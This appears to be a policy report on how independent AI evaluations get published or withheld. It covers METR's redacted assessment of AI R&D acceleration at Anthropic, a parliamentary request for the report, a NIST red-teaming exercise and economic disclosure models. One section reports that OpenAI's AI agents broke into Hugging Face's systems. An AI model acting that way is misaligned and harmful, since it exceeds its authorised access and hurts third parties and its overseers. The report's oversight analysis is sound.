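METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The company gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published two documents on November 5.

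Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Much of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's version of this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR said this figure may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and because unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 may have made later growth look fast. METR also said the figure could turn out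 too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, three of which had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that an observer with only the public models could still have argued that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

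METR's best guess, again very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Human researchers still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. New staff, new data or a single research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff had given a much higher figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May it had been just as sceptical of a staff survey that pointed towards low risk, which suggests it applied a consistent standard.

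The result also surprised METR's own team, which, according to thezvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration. An evaluator can still be wrong about a result it did not expect, but it is less likely to have gone looking for that result.

### How far METR and Anthropic disagreed

For its headline figure, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the company's earlier pace, while Anthropic, in its August statement, compared its current pace with the pace it would have had without AI.

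If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI then makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than double. If the new pace is 3, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Both results are probably slightly low, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

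METR's central estimate does not refute Anthropic's August statement, and it describes a later month. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. Rodriguez describes the threshold as two years of progress in one year, which is close to METR's comparison. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her own reading of the policy and of her colleagues' report.

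METR's second document challenged the August report more directly. After reading the public and private versions of the report, along with other non-public data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A report can understate a trend by leaving out or playing down evidence, so METR's conclusion does not necessarily mean that Anthropic made a false statement.

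Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions freely.

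METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A reader with the full text might therefore have reached a different estimate from METR's. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed figures.

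*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the missing material: indicators of progress in algorithms, detailed analysis of what might slow development, and projections for future models. Readers most needed this evidence to judge whether the acceleration would continue. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Readers could not examine the analysis themselves.

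The notice was much less reassuring than the one on the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, in which METR said that nothing else important was missing. The difference makes redaction statements more credible, because readers would learn nothing from them if METR gave the same reassurance every time.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was concerned about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the drawbacks.

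The second reason is serious, but the same reasoning would justify hiding more evidence as the acceleration grew, when outsiders would need it most. The argument is also much stronger against publishing the full text than against showing it to a few officials who promise to protect it.

### Parliament asks for the full report

The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on October 13, during its inquiry into AI. Anthropic's representative told the committee that the company thought its released models were safe and that the most immediate risk was hacking, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. METR was still working inside Anthropic at the time, so the members could not ask about its findings.

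On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the unredacted report, or some other form of access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction. He set a deadline of December 4.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White gave this one reason for all of the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each of them. Like McCandlish, White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

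Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on publication. Anthropic's reply gave reasons for keeping the information from competitors, who would not see a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, however, and members of Parliament would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR's own researchers found ambiguous. Anthropic could address both problems by letting the AI Security Institute, which it already works with, read the full text and advise the committee.

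Without METR's notice, the committee could not have known how much of the best evidence was missing. But the notice gave nobody a right to see that evidence, and Byrne's letters were only requests.

### What changed after METR's report

Anthropic changed its official position within days. Zinner reports that on November 10 the company amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold. An earlier amendment had said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic based this change on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A system card dated November 9 said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the card assesses one model, while the prospectus covers the company's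 overall direction.

METR's report, Anthropic's own data or its coming share sale could each have been enough to prompt the change. Anthropic had received the unredacted report on October 22, according to Faisal, so the timing fits. The company's last published estimates had also been rising. And it was about to sell shares to the public, when investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of its prospectus.

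McCandlish had also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration within weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy. White's letter a month later mentions a new essay by Amodei on AI legislation but not that analysis.

Later decisions are even harder to trace to METR. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports the delay without connecting it to METR, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

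The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, heard about the acceleration through another channel, a letter from the AI Security Institute. He told a group of senior MPs that the institute had written to him over the weekend, and he read out parts of the letter. The institute reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was accelerating, and it believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace human oversight. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes these passages, which do not include the source of the evidence. The institute may have relied on METR, on its own work or on both. Whatever the source, a public body with direct access to the prime minister could inform him within a few days.

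### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the incident secret, but it still controlled most of the records that could explain it.

OpenAI published its own account in a technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research published theirs on August 26, and METR's *Featured Research* lists it under a title that begins "Brief independent investigation". The two organizations examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The conditions under which the two organizations worked matter more for this report than any difference between the two accounts.

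The investigators had six days at OpenAI, compared with METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, and they could not run the model involved. Being unable to run the model matters more after an incident than in an ordinary evaluation. An evaluator who doubts a result can repeat the test, but an investigator without the model has only the records that the company kept and handed over, and can't recreate anything missing from a transcript.

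METR published the report two weeks after it started work at Anthropic. A proposal in the October negotiations would have barred evaluators from working at two developers at once. If it had applied to whole organisations, it would have ruled out one of these investigations, and few organisations have the skills to do either.

OpenAI was already responding to the break-in when the report reached the company and the public, so the report's separate effect is hard to identify. OpenAI did invite METR back that autumn as one of its embedded assessors.

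### NIST's unpublished red-teaming report

The oldest of the five findings came from a government exercise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework to help organisations identify and manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text or images. That October, at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, NIST helped to organise a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

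A few dozen researchers spent two days attacking several products, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's tool for generating video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They used NIST's framework to organise the work and found that some of its risk categories were too loosely defined to be useful.

NIST did not publish the report on the exercise. The public learned of it in August 2025 from Will Knight's WIRED article *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. People familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One former insider said it had become very difficult to get papers out even under President Biden.

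According to anonymous testimony, NIST officials withheld the report because they guessed that their next superiors would dislike it. Agencies also leave reports unpublished for more ordinary reasons. If the testimony is right, nobody had to order NIST to withhold the report, so an investigator might find no written instruction to suppress it.

The companies whose products were attacked had sent representatives, so they could learn about the weaknesses directly. Other developers and the many organisations using the framework did not learn which parts of it had failed in practice. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its wider risk framework. It also called for an event at which American academics would test AI systems, much like the one whose results NIST had withheld.

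NIST published a separate report on the pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI, but that report did not disclose the results from Arlington.

### Findings that nobody can count

The five cases can show how a finding becomes public or loses its evidence on the way. They can't show how often either happens, because outsiders learn only of findings that somebody releases or leaks.

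That also makes it unwise to compare developers by counting cases. Anthropic appears in three of the five, perhaps because it makes doubtful claims or because it lets outsiders check its claims and publish the results. A developer that refused all outside review, or quietly used a publication veto, would not appear.

NIST's report is the only one of the five that stayed completely unpublished, and one known case is almost no basis for estimating how many such reports exist. One leak would suggest about two reports if half of them eventually leak, or about 50 if one in 50 does.

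Large exercises are also more likely to leak than small ones. Suppose each person who knows about a withheld finding has an independent 2% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one talks is about 55% with 40 people (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and about 8% with four. These figures are invented, but the effect of group size may explain why the known case involved a roomful of researchers at a conference. If a small team tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, a journalist would have far fewer people to ask.

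The published findings may also be milder than the hidden ones. Anthropic could say that it had already fixed the fault Apollo described. METR agreed with the conclusion of the February risk report, and Anthropic broadly agreed with METR in November. Findings like these are easier for a company to release. None of the five cases involves an evaluator who told a developer that a finished model was too dangerous to sell, with no fix available and a launch date approaching. Such a finding would be a much harder test of the terms of publication. There may never have been one, or it may have been kept secret.

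If developers and evaluators publicly registered each evaluation when they agreed on it, anyone could count those that produced no public report. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials before starting them, so that others can see which ones never reported a result. A register of evaluations would not reveal tests that nobody commissioned or show whether a missing result was bad or merely late. It would end the option to withdraw without public notice, which METR offered companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and some companies might then decline to take part.

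## What theory predicts about unwelcome reports

Economists have long studied how people pass on information when they care what the listener does with it. Their models predict which results a self-interested person would hide and how much a careful reader could infer from the silence, but they can't show how many AI evaluations went unpublished. The predictions describe an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

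*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of these models into two groups. In one, people can say anything and the listener can't check it. In the other, they can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. AI evaluation involves both kinds of communication, because outsiders can check a transcript of an AI model's output but not an engineer's general impression that the safeguards are good enough.

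### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a developer's staff tell a minister how safe a model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no outsider can check what they say. The minister wants precautions that fit the true figure. The developer also wants the precautions to depend on the true figure, since an accident would hurt it too, but it wants the minister to treat the model as slightly safer than it is.

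If the minister believed exact figures, the developer would always exaggerate them slightly. The minister would expect this, so exact figures would no longer be informative. Rough categories can still be informative, because an exaggerating developer would have to jump a whole category, and the minister might then relax the precautions more than even the developer wants.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the adviser always reveals only the interval that contains the truth. They assumed that messages affect the two sides only through the decision that follows, that each side knows what the other wants, and that the decision-maker can't promise in advance how to respond.

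Let θ be the model's true safety, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let *a* be the figure the minister acts on. The minister's loss is (θ − *a*)² and the developer's is (θ + *b* − *a*)², where *b* is the developer's bias. The minister acts on the midpoint of the reported category. A developer whose model's safety lies exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between reporting one or the other. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses this condition to derive the rule θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*, which makes each category wider than the one below it by 4*b*.

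With a bias of 0.02, the developer can credibly use up to five categories, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. With a bias of 0.1, it can use at most two, divided at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, its messages carry no information.

In this example, bad news is more precise than good news. When the bias is 0.1, an admission of poor safety places the model somewhere in the bottom 0.3 of the scale, while a favourable message places it anywhere in the top 0.7. An evaluator with the opposite bias, perhaps because its donors are worried about AI, would give vague warnings and precise reassurances.

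*Signaling Games* (2007) proves that if an adviser wants the same decision whatever the truth is, unverifiable messages can't affect that decision. Wolitzky describes an exception for a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the buyer chooses. The seller can honestly say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer that wants a sale but doesn't care which model it sells could similarly be believed about which is safer, though not about whether either is safe enough.

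A second adviser can also help. If two advisers both know the truth and the decision-maker can respond to any disagreement with an action that both dislike, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. Wolitzky warns that such an action may not exist. The result still gives some support to the open letter's demand that developers embed several evaluators, as long as the evaluators don't agree beforehand on what to report.

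### Results that readers can verify

Most findings come with evidence, which makes them harder to lie about, so the main way to hide them is to say nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. He concluded that the salesman would disclose everything relevant to the buyer's decision. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument about product quality a year earlier.

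Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains why, using the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades too. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 also reveal theirs, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to the lowest grades.

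To prove this formally, let *s* be the quality that readers assume when they see no result. The holder of a result *x* publishes it if *x* is greater than *s*, so the unpublished results all lie at or below *s*. Rational readers must therefore set *s* equal to the average of those results. That average is lower than *s* unless *s* is already the worst possible quality, so in equilibrium readers assume that an unpublished result is the worst possible, and holders of anything better publish.

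If these conditions held in AI, no developer would gain anything from a publication veto. But the conditions are demanding. Publication has to be free, and readers have to be unable to ignore a relevant report and able to notice when something is missing. Milgrom points out that this amounts to assuming the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A redaction statement is meant to make that claim believable by having an outsider vouch for it.

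Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and picks the best three for a busy minister to read. Those three average about 0.82. A minister who remembers that the developer chose them will assume the other seven are lower, and the resulting estimate for all ten will be 0.5 on average, which is correct, but a minister who forgets will be far too optimistic. Who writes the summary therefore matters even when the full report is public.

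### Doubt about whether a result exists

Readers often don't know whether there is a result to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure the managers have it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the same problem for sellers, who stay silent when their information is sufficiently bad and pass for sellers who have none.

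Let *q* be the probability that a developer holds an evaluation result. The result *x* is the product's quality, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer that has a result publishes it unless *x* is below some cutoff *t*. If it has no result, it can't prove that.

Silence now comes from two groups. Developers with no result make up a share 1 − *q* of all developers, and their products have an average quality of 1/2. Developers who are hiding a result make up a share *qt*, and their average is *t*/2. The quality that readers assume when they see silence is the weighted average of the two:

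[(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

A developer whose result is exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Rearranging gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

and the solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)). Because results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *t* is also the share of existing results that stay hidden.

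| Chance that a result exists (*q*) | Share of existing results hidden | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

Because of the square root, hiding declines slowly as readers become more certain that a result exists. Even when they are 99% sure, developers still hide the worst 9% of results. A general suspicion that developers test more than they publish therefore only partly reduces hiding, and readers need to know whether a result exists for the particular product they are assessing.

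Publishing the fact that a product was evaluated therefore helps, because it raises *q* to 1 for that product, and silence then counts against the developer as in Milgrom's model. A public register of evaluations would do this without revealing any results. It would also help developers that have no result. When *q* is 0.5, readers treat their products as having a quality of 0.41, although the true average is 0.5. By contrast, METR's offer to let companies withdraw silently and its rule against confirming that it lacks access to a model both preserve the doubt about whether a result exists, which lets developers hide bad ones.

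Disclosing a redaction works in a similar way, but only if the developer could have left the text in. Readers who think a cut might protect the public from a biological threat can't treat it as a bad result. The same equation then applies, with *q* as the chance that the developer was free to publish. Stating the reason for the cut removes much of this doubt.

The penalty for breaking a legal duty to publish changes the calculation. If *q* is 0.5 and a developer that hides a result expects to lose 0.1, on the same scale as quality, the hidden share falls from 41% to about 32%. Ending hiding altogether would take an expected penalty of 0.5, because when nobody else hides anything, readers treat silence as average quality and the holder of the worst result gains 0.5 by keeping quiet. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the actual penalty would have to be 5. A disclosure law with small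 fines and few inspections would therefore mostly bring out the less embarrassing results.

The holder of a result can also hide it when everyone knows it exists, if publishing is costly. Smith covers models in which disclosure costs the holder an amount *c*, for instance because competitors learn something. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the holder hides everything below 2*c*, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of results secret. Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation when American companies redact contracts they must file with the securities regulator, since investors can see that the information exists.

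The cost model also applies to Anthropic's commercial reasons for redacting METR's report. Under this model, a developer reveals a trade secret when the result is flattering enough and cites secrecy when it isn't. Outsiders could look for this pattern by checking whether a developer also withholds comparable evidence when it is favourable.

### Choosing the test

Even a developer that publishes every result can influence decisions through its choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The example works the same way if the prosecutor is a developer and the judge is a regulator.

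Suppose 30 of every 100 products are safe. The regulator approves a product if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, so without a test it approves none. With a perfect test, it would approve the 30 safe products.

The developer can do better with a laxer test that passes every safe product and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones then pass, and 40 unsafe ones fail. A product that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it, so the regulator approves all 60. Approving them is reasonable even though the regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it.

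Let *p* be the prior probability that the product is safe and *r* the lowest probability of safety at which the regulator approves, with *p* below *r*. The regulator's beliefs after the test must average to *p*, because otherwise it could predict its own change of mind. The developer gets the most approvals from a test that leaves the regulator's belief at either 0 or *r*. A share *p*/*r* of products then pass, which here is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

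The regulator gains nothing from the developer's test. If it rejected every product without a test, it would be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, it is right about the 30 safe products it approves and the 40 unsafe ones it rejects, which is also 70. A law that forced the developer to publish all its results would not help, because the developer already publishes them.

An AI developer could get this effect without a dishonest test, by giving evaluators too few days or using scenarios that the model easily recognises as tests. Either choice would let some unsafe models pass while failing few safe ones. Control over commissioning and access can therefore matter more than control over release.

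Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the regulator sees which test the developer chose and that the developer can't falsify the outcome. Their example is registered clinical trials, where departing from the registered design invalidates the study. Wolitzky says the assumption that senders can commit in this way is often inappropriate. Even without that commitment, the developer can't do better than 60%, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this figure is an upper limit for any form of communication.

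*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case in which someone may have influenced an official report and the reader can't tell. Suppose the test is perfect, but there is some chance that the developer has replaced the report with one that always announces a pass. In the example above, once that chance exceeds three-sevenths (about 43%), the regulator stops approving products that pass, even safe ones. Developers with safe products therefore have a selfish reason to give up editorial control.

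The lax test is also fragile, because a pass raises the regulator's confidence only just enough for approval. If the regulator privately thinks that 25% of products are safe, a pass raises the probability to about 44%, and the regulator approves nothing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior belief. A developer in that position would have reason to choose a stricter test, in case the regulator is more sceptical than expected. Regulators can encourage stricter tests by requiring more confidence before they approve a product. If approval required 90% confidence, at most a third of products could be approved, and nine in ten of those would be safe.

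### The evaluator who wants to be invited back

So far the developer has been the one hiding or shaping results. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model also has reasons to soften a report.

Suppose the next invitation is worth *V* to the evaluator, in money or in the opportunity to do its work, and a blunt report lowers the probability of getting it by *D*. If the evaluator softens the report, it has a probability *e* of being exposed, in which case it would lose credibility worth *L*. An evaluator that cares only about these consequences softens the report whenever *DV* is greater than *eL*.

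Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invitation is worth 100 to the evaluator and that a blunt report reduces the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. Being blunt then means an average loss of 30. If exposure would mean losing 200 but the chance of it is only 10%, softening the report means an average loss of 20, so the evaluator softens it. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the average loss from softening rises to 40 and the evaluator stays blunt. Publishing successive drafts would raise the chance of exposure.

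An evaluator that expects bluntness to count against it has a reason to soften its report, even if the developer makes no threat. The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, which reduces *D* towards zero. Economists have tested a similar change with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Selection can produce the same bias without any evaluator softening a report. Suppose there are equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, all honest, and developers invite the strict ones back 60% of the time and the lenient ones 90% of the time. After five rounds, about 88% of the evaluators still working would be lenient, and checking individual reports for dishonesty would not reveal the bias.

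Evaluators want readers to trust them, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, found that experts who want to appear well informed also convey less than they know. In their model, readers judge an expert by comparing the advice with what later happens. Experts with extreme evidence are tempted to move their forecasts closer to what everyone already believes, because an extreme forecast is more likely to look foolish. In the most informative equilibrium, experts send at most two messages, which convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength.

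An evaluator in this position might call a model "concerning" whether the evidence was mildly worrying or alarming. Publishing the evidence too, as Cotra wants, would let readers see which it was. Protection against retaliation would help less, because the evaluator is worried about being wrong in public.

### Where the models break

Real companies disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if bad news emerges late. Similar motives could explain why Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4.

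CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a company may not know what its audience wants to hear. A high score on a hacking test, for example, could attract customers but alarm a regulator. The models above apply only when audiences agree on how good or bad a piece of news is, and there is no such agreement about many AI capabilities.

Readers are also not perfectly rational. Suppose everyone has been told that a result exists, but a share *n* of readers take silence to mean average quality. If the developer cares about the average reader's opinion, it hides results below *n*/(1 + *n*). It hides about 17% of results if a fifth of readers are this trusting, and a third if half are. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models a similar uncertainty among financial advisers, who don't know how well a client understands their motives. A register or a redaction statement therefore works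 best when journalists or officials tell other readers what a gap may mean.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician, the lobbyist pays either for a fully revealing study or for none. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, or that lobbyists can't commit to leaving the results unaltered, though other preferences could also make a slanted study worthwhile.

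The larger gap concerns what happens after a reader believes the report. In all of these models, the decision follows automatically from the reader's beliefs and preferences. A minister may be convinced that an AI model is dangerous and still approve it because of jobs, a rival country or an election. The theoretical models can represent such pressures only as a lower bar for approval. If a minister starts out thinking a product is 30% likely to be safe and will block it only below 10%, a warning has to be nearly four times as likely to come from an unsafe product as from a safe one to change the decision. A weaker warning could be published in full and believed without keeping the product off the market.

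The models also omit delay, divided responsibility, and officials who agree with a report but never act on it. Only observing real officials can show how common these failures are.

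## Experiments on who pays the inspector and whether results are published

Inspectors who need a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their reports, but how often they do so has to be measured. Four economists measured it among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a different way of choosing and paying the auditors. Other researchers have studied what happens when an agency publishes what it knows about workplaces, restaurants or surgeons. None of these studies involved AI.

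### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the Gujarat High Court responded by requiring outside audits of polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

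The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

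Manufacturers wanted to abolish the audits and complained that the board never did anything with the reports. According to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

By then the board was already working with researchers on a two-year trial. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants that qualified for private audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

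- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

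Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These back-checks showed how honest the ordinary reports were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. A reading just under the limit is less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

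Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system, so the change was not due to better auditors.

The new system did less to reduce missing audits. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no report. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

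### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants, including those that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes the result as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes it sound broader than it was.

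A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the estimated effect larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. According to the board's own records, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded it more than tenfold. This suggests that more accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

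### What the trial can't separate

The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Even with back-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment alone would not get the measurements done if the fee didn't cover their cost.

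The timing of the accuracy bonus suggests that it mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else that changed for those plants that January could have caused the jump. There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check of one of their clients.

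This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to copy only part of the reform, as Gujarat itself did. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random, and they receive a fixed fee. But 3ie found that as of 2019 the board still had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials looked over the audit reports instead. The state had adopted an untested version of the reform, without the part most likely to catch a false reading. Plants can no longer choose a lenient auditor, which may be enough to improve the reports, but the trial doesn't show whether it is.

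The AI literature sometimes makes the same simplification. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing audits for AI, cites the trial as evidence that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors. It concludes that, ideally, the audited company should neither choose nor pay its auditor. This is sensible, but the trial supports it only as part of a package that also checked the auditors' work.

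### Publishing safety violations

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, not to the public, whereas the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about some of the violations it found. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release describing faults such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

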